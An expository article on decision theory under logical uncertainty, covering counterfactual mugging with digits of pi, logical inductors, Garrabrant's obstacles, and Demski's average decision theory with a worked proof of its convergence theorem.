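# Choosing a decision policy by its long-run average utility over repeated problems

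## Decision problems that turn on unknown mathematical facts

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Most of the theory deals with ignorance of ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed. But an agent can also be ignorant of mathematical facts, because working them out takes time. Since 2009, writers on the forum LessWrong and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley have asked how an agent should act when a decision depends on such a fact. The difficult cases are those where the agent has already done the calculation, but agents who act on the result do worse overall than agents who ignore it. In 2017, Abram Demski proposed average decision theory in response to these cases. In this theory, the agent judges each strategy by the mean payoff it would have earned over a long series of similar problems.

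### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

The usual rule of choice is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average over its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An even bet that wins $6 or loses $4 has an expected value of $1, so an agent that cares only about money, and equally about every dollar, should take it. (The examples that follow all assume such an agent.)

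The rule does not specify which probabilities the agent should use, and Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows that this matters. A predictor with an excellent record has placed two boxes in front of the agent. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent may take either the opaque box or both boxes.

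Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by their probability given the action. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on this reckoning and taking both is worth $11,000. Causal decision theory uses a different average, which Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes as

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · u(A, K)

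where A is an action, each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does, and u(A, K) is the utility of doing A if K holds. In Newcomb's problem the hypotheses come down to "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". The agent's choice cannot alter which of them is true, and under either one, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

Philosophers still disagree about who is right. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends taking both boxes even when both are transparent. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose theory he is criticising, hold that a pattern of behaviour is rational if agents who have it fare well. Most work on mathematical uncertainty adopts their view, at least as a working assumption.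 Readers who agree with Schwarz will find what follows much less puzzling.

### Counterfactual mugging with a fair coin

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which the agent, unlike in Newcomb's problem, learns something important before it chooses. Omega, an honest and wholly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the money. The agent knew nothing of the deal before the toss, so it could not have bound itself by contract, and it will never meet Omega again.

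Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying only loses $100. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing at that point, although both would have favoured agreeing to the deal in advance, as the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes. An agent that follows either theory therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before such encounters, which is an uncomfortable property for a theory of rational choice.

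The story is artificial, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent game that is less so. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob faces a penalty of his own that makes honesty his best course. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, p is zero and she loses nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, so if she always shows low cards, he infers that any hidden card is high. She then loses a dollar on every high card, an average of 50 cents per draw. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Keeping a secret requires behaving the same way whether or not there is anything to hide, so Alice must give up the 25 cents she could save by showing a low card.

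Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the best-known proposal under which an agent pays Omega. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before the information arrived. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) models the mugging as a short computer program with two equally weighted runs, and the agent starts each run with $100. An agent that pays ends one run with nothing and the other with $10,100, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses ends both with $100. Omega's predictions need not be perfect. At these stakes, paying still gives the higher average if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

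The later form of the theory chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the quantity to maximise as

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

Here f maps every input the agent might receive to an output, E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is the utility of that history, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E supposing that it implements f. The agent finds the best f without consulting any input. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the output f assigns to it.

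The choice of policy in this scheme depends on the probabilities the agent starts with. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent expects to meet one or the other, refusing becomes the better policy once the chance of No-mega exceeds about one in three. This dependence on starting probabilities is tolerable for coins and predictors, because a Bayesian agent has a prior (a probability for every possibility, fixed before any evidence) and can always go back to it.

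### The same problem with a digit of pi

Omega can replace the coin toss with a logical coin, a mathematical fact such as the parity of a far-off digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100 had it been even. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, a later LessWrong post, calls this version "counterlogical mugging".

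Suppose the agent computes the digit and finds that it is even. After a coin toss, the agent could describe a world in which the coin fell the other way, but it cannot consistently describe one in which the digit is odd. It now assigns probability zero to "odd", so the expected value of paying is 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100. Paying also doesn't change the digit.

UDT's remedy was to return to the prior, but the standard theory of probability supplies no suitable prior for a digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, and the laws of probability require a conclusion to be at least as probable as whatever implies it. An ideal Bayesian must therefore, from the beginning, be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, so it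 has no earlier, more ignorant state to return to. Real agents do have such states, but no accepted theory specifies what their probabilities should have been, or how much arithmetic they should pretend not to have done. Dai saw this gap in 2009 and left the probabilities to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

The main argument for paying the $100 comes from *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), another LessWrong post. In its example, an AI that cannot compute the millionth digit of pi has to write a successor program that can. The successor will face Omega, and the winnings will go to the original AI. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked. This amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and an AI that regards the two as equally likely should accept. So it writes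 a successor that pays even after seeing that the digit is even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the resulting conflict: an agent too weak to compute the digit should pay, and an agent to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse, yet the weak agent would never choose to build a strong agent that refuses.

One objection, raised by a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is that the problem is not well defined. Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done had it verified that the digit was even. But if the digit is odd, a sound verification would have shown that it was odd, so there is no fact about what would have happened otherwise. This objection has some force when the agent checks the digit itself, but less when Omega only tells the agent the parity, because a program has a definite output even for a false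 message.

Even an agent willing to assign a prior to a mathematical fact must decide which prior to use. According to a comment on *The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging*, that depends on how Omega picked the fact. If Omega uses the first digit of some huge tower of exponents, the relevant distribution is Benford's law, which favours low leading digits and makes an odd one about 61 per cent likely. If Omega uses a digit of pi, a uniform distribution is more natural. At Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy under either prior, because the winning side only needs a prior probability above about 1 per cent. With closer stakes, the better policy could depend on which prior the agent uses. Demski and Garrabrant list the general problem, "logical updatelessness", among the field's open questions.

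### Logical inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues set out to provide part of what is missing, a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical claims that an agent has not yet settled. They imagine a stock market with a share for every sentence φ of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1, at which it must buy or sell, and this price serves as its probability for φ. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything with a proof of at most n characters.

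Traders watch the prices and place orders. A trader exploits the market if, on every valuation that the published theorems still allow, its net worth has a fixed lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars, and it then makes 50 cents a day forever. A market is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it with an efficient strategy, meaning one whose orders for day n can be computed in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The main theorem of *Logical Induction* is that, for any deductive process, an algorithm exists that produces such a market.

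This condition implies that the price of each sentence converges to a limit, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. It also implies that, if the digits of pi are hard to predict, an inductor will eventually price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 per cent for large n, and "the nth digit is even" at about one half. The inductor therefore has usable odds on a digit well before it can compute that digit.

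A later proof uses one of these results, provability induction. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be a sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write out, however hard they are to prove. Then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 as n grows. If every sentence in the sequence is instead disprovable, P_n(φ_n) tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues sketch the proof with a trader that waits for a day when the price P_n(φ_n) is below 1 − ε, for a small fixed ε. The trader buys one share, holds it until the deductive process proves the sentence, and starts again. Each cycle earns at least ε from the same initial dollar. If the price fell below 1 − ε infinitely often, the trader would make unlimited profits, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

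The theorem matters because an inductor can become confident in a claim long before the claim can be proved. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. For each n, one can prove that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, but this may take an enormous number of days. For large enough n, an inductor still assigns the nth claim a high probability by day n, based on the pattern in earlier cases.

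The inductor's prices for sentences about a computable quantity X also yield E_n(X), its estimate of X on day n. Let X be the payoff of a policy of paying Omega in the digit-of-pi problem. While the inductor prices "even" at one half, E_n(X) is about $4,950. If the digit is even, E_n(X) moves towards −$100 as the proof becomes available. So an agent that acts on its latest expectations will refuse to pay in just the cases where Omega asks.

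These guarantees, and everything built on them, are limited because provability induction permits any finite number of badly wrong prices before prices converge. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds", or in the limit. They also point out that the algorithm supplies beliefs but does not make decisions. How an agent should use those beliefs has to be specified separately.

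### Garrabrant's two obstacles

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, April 2017) gives two reasons why an agent cannot decide well just by taking the action with the higher conditional expectation under the inductor.

The first obstacle is that an agent does not observe the results of actions it does not take. The inductor estimates what an action would yield from bets that are conditional on the action, and these bets are void if the agent does something else. A trader with enough money can therefore push the estimate for a good action down to almost nothing. The agent then avoids the action, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. In Garrabrant's example, the agent keeps taking $5 when it could take $10. Occasional random exploration supplies the missing data, but it causes other problems when others are predicting the agent.

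The second obstacle, "no updatelessness for computations", is counterfactual mugging rebuilt with logical inductors. On each round n there is a hidden bit b_n, equal to 0 or 1 with even odds. Formally it is a sentence that the axioms of arithmetic leave open, with a truth value chosen at random. The agent's inductor knows the bit by day n. A predictor has a far more powerful inductor, Q_n, but receives the bits much later, so on day n it still regards b_n as a fair coin. By assumption, it also knows exactly what the agent would do if told either value. The agent takes 5 or 10, and its utility is

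U_n = (A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n(A_n=5 | b_n=0)) / 1000

A_n is the amount the agent takes. Q_n(A_n=5 | b_n=0) is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the 5, given that the bit is 0. Multiplying by b_n means the agent gets the bonus of up to 100 only when the bit is 1, and dividing by 1000 keeps the utility between 0 and 1. With an accurate predictor, the four possible policies do as follows.

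| Policy | Utility if the bit is 0 | Utility if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Take 5 only if the bit is 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 5 only if the bit is 0 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

The last policy is the best, but the agent does not find it. The agent takes the 10 whichever bit it sees. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done with a 0, which it can no longer affect. When the bit is 0, the bonus is multiplied by zero. Garrabrant shows that the agent eventually takes the 10 almost always and gets less than a fifth of the utility it could have had. Exploration does not help, because the predictor can foresee it and the trial actions only confirm that 10 beats 5 for either value of the bit. An agent that had not yet learned b_n would want to commit to the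 better policy, so the procedure also fails by its own standards.

A Bayesian agent could avoid the problem as UDT does, by choosing its response to both values of the bit using a prior that gives each value probability one half. Garrabrant objects that a logical inductor has no such prior. It has different prices each day, and its early prices are not based on careful consideration of everything the agent might later discover.

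### From a single problem to a sequence

The rival proposals for dealing with these obstacles all treat the agent's problem as one member of an infinite sequence of problems, and they require the agent to behave well in the limit. This approach is almost unavoidable with logical inductors, because an inductor may be wrong about any particular digit. That rules out a guarantee about a single encounter with Omega, but a guarantee about the long run may be possible.

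A sequence of problems can also partly replace the missing prior. If Omega returns repeatedly with a new digit of pi each time, and even and odd digits turn up equally often, an agent that always pays loses $100 in about half the rounds and gains $10,000 in about half. Its long-run average is again $4,950 per round. This average depends on the frequencies of the digits, so it holds even if the agent knows the digit in every round. Proposals differ over whether the agent should compare averages over all rounds so far, consider only the expected payoff of the present round, choose a policy from an earlier state of belief, or learn from the payoffs it has received.

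## Choosing the strategy with the best average over all rounds so far

Average decision theory addresses only the second of Garrabrant's obstacles, the lack of updatelessness for computations. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) assumes that the first has been overcome, so the agent has reliable information about what would have happened had it acted differently. Demski then asks whether that would be enough to make an agent pay Omega when a digit of pi turns out even.

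Demski gives the agent a hypothetical formal system called LC. Its theorems are logical counterfactuals, claims about what would have followed if a fixed computation had given a different output. The agent trusts these theorems at least as much as any intuition about what might have been. It can't get stuck taking $5 in the false belief that $10 would be worse, because if it believes $10 would be worse, then by assumption it is right. Demski acknowledges that this solves the problem by stipulation.

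But even perfect counterfactuals do not make the agent pay in a single round. A correct counterfactual about paying changes the agent's action but not the digit, so paying still only loses $100.

Demski proposes comparing strategies over many rounds that use different digits of pi. Some of those digits are odd, and in those rounds a strategy of paying earns $10,000. We can therefore compare the strategies without imagining that pi has different digits.

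### The rule

Demski represents a decision problem as a computation, U_n, that takes no input and returns a rational number, the agent's utility. In Omega's game, the program would compute the nth decimal of pi, run the agent's code to see how it responds to a request for $100, and return −100, 0 or 10,000. The program contains the agent A, whose output on problem n is A(n). Because the program takes no input, we can't give it a different agent to run. It has a single value, so we need a counterfactual to define what the value would have been if the agent had been different.

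The running average over the first n problems is

Ū_n = (U_1 + U_2 + … + U_n) / n

The average credited to another strategy B, written here as Ū_n(B), is the number u for which

A := B □→ Ū_n = u

The box-arrow means "if the left side were the case, the right side would be". The left side is the supposition that, on every problem, the agent gives the output that B normally gives. Demski writes this as an assignment, A := B, so that the agent changes to match B. A plain equation, A = B, would also hold if B changed to match the agent, and we can't learn how good B is from that scenario.

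The substitution applies to every round at once. It also affects everything that depends on the agent's code, so a predictor that had studied the code would have predicted B's choices. Demski assumes that Ū_n(B) is computable, but he only hopes that LC can express the assignment. Where such counterfactuals might come from is a separate, harder question.

The agent also needs a finite list of strategies B_1, …, B_M and a margin ε greater than zero. On problem n it does the following:

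1. It works out which strategy it selected on problem n−1. Call this strategy B_x. (On problem 1 it uses a strategy fixed in advance.)
2. It computes Ū_{n−1}(B_m) for every strategy on the list.
3. If some strategy B_y has an average more than ε above that of B_x, it selects B_y. Otherwise it keeps B_x.
4. It gives the output that the selected strategy gives on problem n.

As written, the definition lets the agent move to any strategy that leads by more than ε. In Demski's informal description, the agent moves to whichever strategy is currently doing best, which is the natural way to choose. His theorem holds under both readings.

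The margin is an amount of utility and is unrelated to Garrabrant's ε, which is the frequency of random exploration. An agent following average decision theory doesn't explore, because LC already supplies the payoffs of the strategies it isn't using.

Demski includes the margin to stop the agent from switching back and forth forever. For example, suppose strategy B earns 0.5 in the first round and then 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while strategy C earns 0 in the first round and then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Both average one half in the long run. An agent with no margin follows B in round 2, because B is ahead, and earns nothing while C earns 1. C is now ahead, so the agent follows C in round 3, when C earns nothing. The agent keeps switching this way and earns zero in every round after the first. However, the two strategies' averages differ by only 0.5/n after n rounds, so with a margin of 0.01, the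 agent stops switching by round 50 and averages one half from then on.

### Why the comparison stops at the previous round

When deciding on problem n, the agent compares averages only up to problem n−1, because the program U_n usually contains A(n). If A(n) had to evaluate U_n before giving an output, it would be running a program that runs A(n), which would run U_n again. Demski notes that this loop might be avoidable, because the agent evaluates U_n only on the supposition that it behaves like B. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, including one more round changes an average over n rounds by at most 1/n, so the effect of leaving out the current problem shrinks to zero as n grows.

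Stopping at n−1 also means that the nth digit does not affect the choice of strategy for round n, which matters for Omega's game. The agent may know that digit, and a strategy may use it, but by then the agent has already chosen which strategy to follow.

Demski treats each U_n as a separate decision problem, and the agent aims to get high utility on the problem it faces. The running average is only a tool for that purpose. He rejects reading n as a date and the average as the agent's earnings to date. If the payoff on one problem depends on the agent's output on another, he treats this as interaction with a separate version of the agent. In a later post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he repeats that in sequences of this kind the agent is supposed to care only about the single instance and not about any total.

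The algorithm fits this reading because the agent needs no memory. It computes what it selected on problem n−1, which requires computing what it selected on problem n−2, and so on back to the first. A new agent given problem 1,000 could reconstruct the whole history from the problem definitions.

### Omega and the first ten decimals of pi

In this version of Omega's game, round n uses the nth decimal of pi, and the stakes are the same as before. The list contains two strategies, "pay" and "refuse", and both respond to the request without checking the digit. (The restriction matters. A strategy that checked, and agreed to pay only when Omega's claim about the digit was false, would collect on odd digits and lose nothing on even ones. Here the list simply leaves it out.)

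Suppose the margin is $1 and the agent starts with "refuse". The first ten decimals of pi are 1415926535. "Refuse" earns nothing in any round, so its average stays at zero.

| Round | Decimal | Payoff of "pay" | Running average of "pay" | Agent follows | Agent's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | refuse | $0 |
| 2 | 4 | −$100 | $4,950 | pay | −$50 |
| 3 | 1 | $10,000 | $6,633 | pay | $3,300 |
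| 4 | 5 | $10,000 | $7,475 | pay | $4,975 |
| 5 | 9 | $10,000 | $7,980 | pay | $5,980 |
| 6 | 2 | −$100 | $6,633 | pay | $4,967 |
| 7 | 6 | −$100 | $5,671 | pay | $4,243 |
| 8 | 5 | $10,000 | $6,213 | pay | $4,963 |
| 9 | 3 | $10,000 | $6,633 | pay | $5,522 |
| 10 | 5 | $10,000 | $6,970 | pay | $5,970 |

In round 1 the digit is odd, but Omega pays nothing because the agent would have refused to pay. In round 2 the agent works out that it selected "refuse" in round 1, and it compares the two strategies' averages over that one round. Paying would have earned it $10,000, and refusing earned it $0. The difference is more than $1, so it selects "pay". Omega then tells it that the second decimal is 4 and asks for the money. The agent hands over the $100, even though it can verify the digit and knows that it will get nothing in return.

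After two rounds the agent's average is −$50, while the average for "pay" is $4,950 because it is credited with $10,000 from round 1 that the agent never received. The gap between the two averages is $1,000 after ten rounds and $10,000/n after n rounds. It shrinks toward zero as n grows, so starting with the wrong strategy doesn't lower the agent's long-run average.

Nothing that is likely to happen to the digits would make the agent change back. If a share f of the digits so far are odd, "pay" has an average of

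10,000f − 100(1 − f) = 10,100f − 100

This is negative only if f is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If odd and even digits are equally common in the long run, the average tends to $4,950, as in the game with a fair coin.

Demski says that the agent collects $10,000 half the time, but nobody has proved this. Mathematicians expect pi to be normal, meaning that in the long run every block of digits appears as often as any other of the same length. Scientific American's *Do the Digits of Pi Actually Contain All of Shakespeare?* explains that statistical tests on trillions of digits agree with this, but for all anyone can prove, the digit 5 might never appear again after the quadrillionth place. According to *Is Π Normal?*, nobody even knows, trivial cases aside, whether any particular block of digits occurs infinitely often. Demski's theorem requires the running averages to have limits, and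 nobody has proved that the share of even digits has one. For Omega's game with pi, this requirement is therefore only conjectured to hold, though the conjecture has a great deal of numerical support.

The limiting average of "pay" is provably $4,950 if Omega uses 0.123456789101112… instead of pi. The decimals of this number are the whole numbers written one after another, and mathematicians have proved that it is normal in base ten. Its digits are much easier to compute than those of pi, but the agent still pays, because average decision theory doesn't take into account how hard a digit is to compute. This conflicts with one judgement in the 2013 workshop notes on logical priors, that an agent should refuse to pay when the digit is as obvious to it as 1 = 1.

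### The hidden-bit problem

Garrabrant's own example does not depend on an unproved conjecture, because he stipulates that its bits are random. When the bit is 1, the large bonus goes to an agent that would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. If a share r of the bits so far have been 1, and the predictor is accurate, the four strategies have these averages:

| Strategy | Running average | Value at r = ½ |
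|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 if b=0, 5 if b=1 | 0.010 − 0.005r | 0.0075 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 + 0.100r | 0.055 |
| 5 if b=0, 10 if b=1 | 0.005 + 0.105r | 0.0575 |

The bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so by the law of large numbers r tends to one half with probability 1. The last column therefore gives the limits.

Garrabrant showed that an agent using its latest expectations ends up almost always taking the 10, which averages about 0.010. Suppose an agent following average decision theory also starts with "always take 10", has a margin of 0.001, and sees a 0 followed by a 1. After the first round, "always take 10" averages 0.010 and both strategies that take the 5 on a 0 average 0.005, so the agent keeps its strategy. After the second round, "5 if b=0, 10 if b=1" averages (0.005 + 0.110)/2 = 0.0575. This beats "always take 10" by 0.0475,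 which is more than the margin, so the agent switches. From then on, it takes the 5 when the bit is 0, giving up 0.005, and takes the 10 when the bit is 1, collecting the full bonus.

An updateless agent with a prior of one half on each value of the bit would choose this same policy. Garrabrant's difficulty was that a logical inductor has no such prior to go back to. Here the agent uses the record of past bits in place of that prior. It ignores the present bit only when selecting a strategy, and still uses it when acting, since the winning strategy takes different amounts for 0 and 1.

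The example also shows that a margin can keep an agent from switching to the best strategy. That strategy leads "always take 5" by 0.005r, which can never be more than 0.005. An agent that starts with "always take 5" and has a margin of 0.005 will therefore never switch, and in the long run it will average 0.0025 less per round than the best strategy. To be sure of ending with the best of the four, the agent needs a margin smaller than 0.0025, the gap between the two highest limits. It can choose such a margin only if it knows roughly how far apart the strategies are.

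### Independence and tail-dependence

The agent in the pi example made a mistake in round 1, but the mistake's effect on its average faded. This isn't guaranteed for every sequence of problems, so the theorem needs a condition that ensures it, and Demski defines two such conditions.

A sequence is independent if changing the agent's output on one problem does not affect its utility on any other. In symbols, for any m different from n, if U_n = u, then A(m) := a □→ U_n = u. Omega's game with successive digits is independent, provided Omega judges each round by what the agent would do in that round.

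The theorem uses the second, weaker condition, tail-dependence. Two strategies are convergent if they give the same output on every problem from some point on. A sequence is tail-dependent if, whenever strategies B and C are convergent and the average of B has a limit, the average of C has the same limit. This means that no finite number of early outputs can affect the long-run average.

If independence holds whichever strategy one starts from, it implies tail-dependence. Two strategies B and C that agree after round N earn the same in every later round, so from then on their totals differ by a fixed amount D. Their averages after n rounds differ by D/n, which tends to zero.

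An iterated version of Newcomb's problem shows that the converse fails and why the weaker condition is useful. In round n, the predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box if the agent took only that box in round n−1, and otherwise leaves it empty. The transparent box always holds $1,000. The payoff in each round depends on the previous round's output, so the sequence is not independent. But two strategies that agree from round N on earn the same from round N+1 on, so the sequence is tail-dependent.

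Always taking one box has a limiting average of $1 million, and always taking both has $1,000. Alternating between the two yields $1,001,000 in one round and nothing in the next, an average of $500,500. An agent with these three strategies on its list will settle on taking one box. Taking both would bring in an extra $1,000 in any single round, but the agent does not do so because the supposition A := B changes its outputs in all rounds together and so includes the effect of each choice on the next round's box.

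Tail-dependence rules out problems in which one early choice matters forever. The agent ignores such effects when it chooses, and Demski considers this one of the theory's defects.

### The convergence theorem

Demski's theorem applies when the agent has a finite list of strategies, the sequence of problems is tail-dependent, and the average Ū_n(B_m) tends to a limit L_m for every strategy B_m on the list. The agent's own average then also tends to a limit, which is at least L_m − ε for every m. So in the long run, the agent averages at most ε less than the best strategy on its list.

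To prove this, Demski notes that every average eventually varies by less than ε/2, since there are finitely many strategies and each average has a limit. He says the agent never switches again after this point, because its current strategy can never fall more than ε behind another. It follows one strategy forever, so by tail-dependence it has that strategy's limiting average.

The step about never switching again is not quite right. Suppose the margin is $1 and the agent is following a strategy whose average is always zero. Another strategy averages 99.9 cents for a million rounds, then rises to $1.001 and settles at $1. Both averages are within 50 cents of their limits from the start, but the agent will still switch after a million rounds. The agent could also be following a strategy that is already far behind when the averages settle.

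The theorem survives, because such late switches can only go in one direction. Choose N so that from round N on every average is within ε/2 of its limit:

|Ū_n(B_m) − L_m| < ε/2 for all m and all n ≥ N

Suppose the agent switches from B_x to B_y on the basis of averages up to some round k ≥ N. By the rule, Ū_k(B_y) > Ū_k(B_x) + ε. Combining this with the bounds on both averages gives

L_y > Ū_k(B_y) − ε/2 > Ū_k(B_x) + ε/2 > L_x

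So every late switch takes the agent to a strategy with a strictly higher limit. The agent can therefore never return to a strategy it has left, and with M strategies it can make at most M − 1 late switches. After the last one, it follows a single strategy, B_x, forever.

The rest of the proof then goes through. The agent and B_x are convergent, so by tail-dependence the agent's average tends to L_x. And because the agent never leaves B_x again, no other strategy is ever more than ε ahead:

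Ū_k(B_m) ≤ Ū_k(B_x) + ε for all m and all later k

Letting k grow gives L_m ≤ L_x + ε, which is the guarantee.

The argument uses the finite list twice, first to find a single N that works for every strategy and then to limit the number of late switches. It uses the margin to show that a late switch is always an improvement. Demski says that the agent could set ε to zero if it knew that only one strategy was optimal, since two averages can keep overtaking each other forever only if their limits are equal. This is correct if the agent always moves to the current leader. If it may move to any strategy that is ahead of its current one, it could alternate forever between two suboptimal strategies whose averages have the same limit. Demski doubts that the theory can do without either the margin or the finite list.

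### When the averages take too long to compute

So far the agent has computed every average exactly, which may be unrealistic. If Omega uses the digit in position 10ⁿ rather than position n, the agent doesn't have time to compute the digits it needs on problem n. Demski suggests that it use a logical inductor's estimates of the averages instead. He states that E_n(Ū_n(B)) tends to the same limit as Ū_n(B), however slowly the exact values become available. He does not explain why, but it follows from provability induction, the result that the probability an inductor assigns on day n to the nth theorem in an efficiently generated list tends to 1 as n grows.

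We scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and let L be the limit of Ū_n(B). We then choose rational numbers p and q, however close together, with p < L < q. From some round N on, the average lies between p and q. Let φ_n be the sentence "Ū_n(B) is greater than p and less than q". For every n from N on, this sentence is true, and it can be proved by carrying out the computation of the average, which is computable. For the finitely many n below N, we replace φ_n with a trivial theorem such as 1 + 1 = 2.

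Every sentence in the resulting list is a theorem. The list is easy to generate, even if the theorems are hard to prove, because writing φ_n only requires inserting n into a fixed text. By provability induction, P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. So for large n, the inductor assigns probability close to 1 by day n to the average up to round n lying between p and q, even if confirming this by calculation would take another million years. L, N, p and q must exist, but the agent does not need to know them, because the inductor's guarantee covers every list that some efficient program could produce.

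It remains to get from these probabilities to an estimate. Garrabrant and colleagues define the estimate of a quantity X between 0 and 1 as

E_n(X) = (1/n) · [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")]

This is the average probability that X exceeds each of n evenly spaced thresholds. If the inductor is nearly certain that X lies between p and q, it assigns a probability near 1 to X exceeding each threshold below p and near 0 to X exceeding each threshold above q, so the average lies between p and q, apart from a small error. This step requires the prices to be accurate across all the thresholds together, which a version of provability induction for expectations provides. Since p and q can be as close to L as desired, E_n(Ū_n(B)) tends to L.

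The agent can now use these estimates in step 2 of the rule. The convergence proof still holds, because it only requires that the numbers being compared tend to the limits L_m. As with other results about logical inductors, the proof gives no bound on how long convergence will take.

An inductor's estimates caused both of Garrabrant's obstacles, but they are harmless here. The first obstacle arose because bets about an untaken action were void. Here the bets concern Ū_n(B), which by assumption has a definite, computable value whether or not the agent ever follows B. Every bet is therefore eventually settled, and a trader that holds the price at a false value loses money. Demski's assumption about LC removes the obstacle, so the result depends on that assumption.

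The second obstacle arose because the agent rejected the better policy once it learned the bit. An average over many rounds is much less sensitive to a single fact. If the inductor assigns probability one half to "even" for some digit and then learns that the digit is even, its estimate of the average for "pay" over n rounds falls by only $5,050/n. This may move the estimate further from the true average for a while, but the estimate is exact once the inductor has learned all n digits. An agent using average decision theory can therefore rely on the most advanced state of its inductor, without ignoring any digit it has learned.

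### Averaging as uncertainty about which problem one is in

One commenter on Demski's post compared averaging with asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal that picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff on the present round. If the agent already knows the digit when it forms its expectations, the expected payoff of paying jumps between −$100 and $10,000 from one round to the next. Asymptotic decision theory needs expectations that converge, so it cannot evaluate this strategy. The commenter suggested that averaging gives a more updateless result because it adds artificial logical uncertainty, which smooths out the jumps.

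Demski replied that he had not thought of it that way but could see it. He considered tail-dependence more important. He thought asymptotic decision theory can handle only problems where the best strategy is to make the same move every time, while a condition on average payoffs also allows problems with complicated best strategies, including some that depend on earlier rounds.

The commenter then asked whether averaging was a kind of "un-updating", in which the agent starts from what it knows now and works back to a less informed view. Demski thought it was not, because an agent that un-updates picks a particular fact to pretend not to know and returns its inductor to an earlier state, while average decision theory uses the latest state. He wrote that any artificial uncertainty, if there is some, is more like pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing.

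The arithmetic supports this description exactly. Suppose an agent knows the first ten decimals of pi but not which of the ten rounds it is in, and considers each equally likely. Three of the ten decimals are even, so for this agent a policy of paying has an expected value of

0.3 × (−$100) + 0.7 × $10,000 = $6,970

This is the running average of "pay" after ten rounds. In general, Ū_n(B) is the expected payoff of B to an agent that is equally likely to be in any of the first n rounds. The agent keeps all its mathematical knowledge and is uncertain only about which round it is in.

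The pretence applies only when the agent compares strategies. When it acts, it knows which round it is in, and a strategy on its list may depend on n in any way. If the list included a strategy of refusing in round 2 and paying in every other round, the agent would credit it with $100 more in total than "pay". That advantage would average $10 per round after ten rounds and would be less than the margin of $1 after more than a hundred.

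Demski wants the agent to care only about the problem in front of it. In a round with an even digit, the agent knows that paying yields −$100 and refusing yields nothing. The average gives it a reason to pay only if it judges its choice as though it might have been in some other round. The earlier argument about an AI writing its successor may persuade it to do so, because an AI that did not yet know which digit its successor would face would want the successor to pay. The theorem shows that the rule finds the strategy with the best average, but not why an agent in a losing round should want to follow that strategy.

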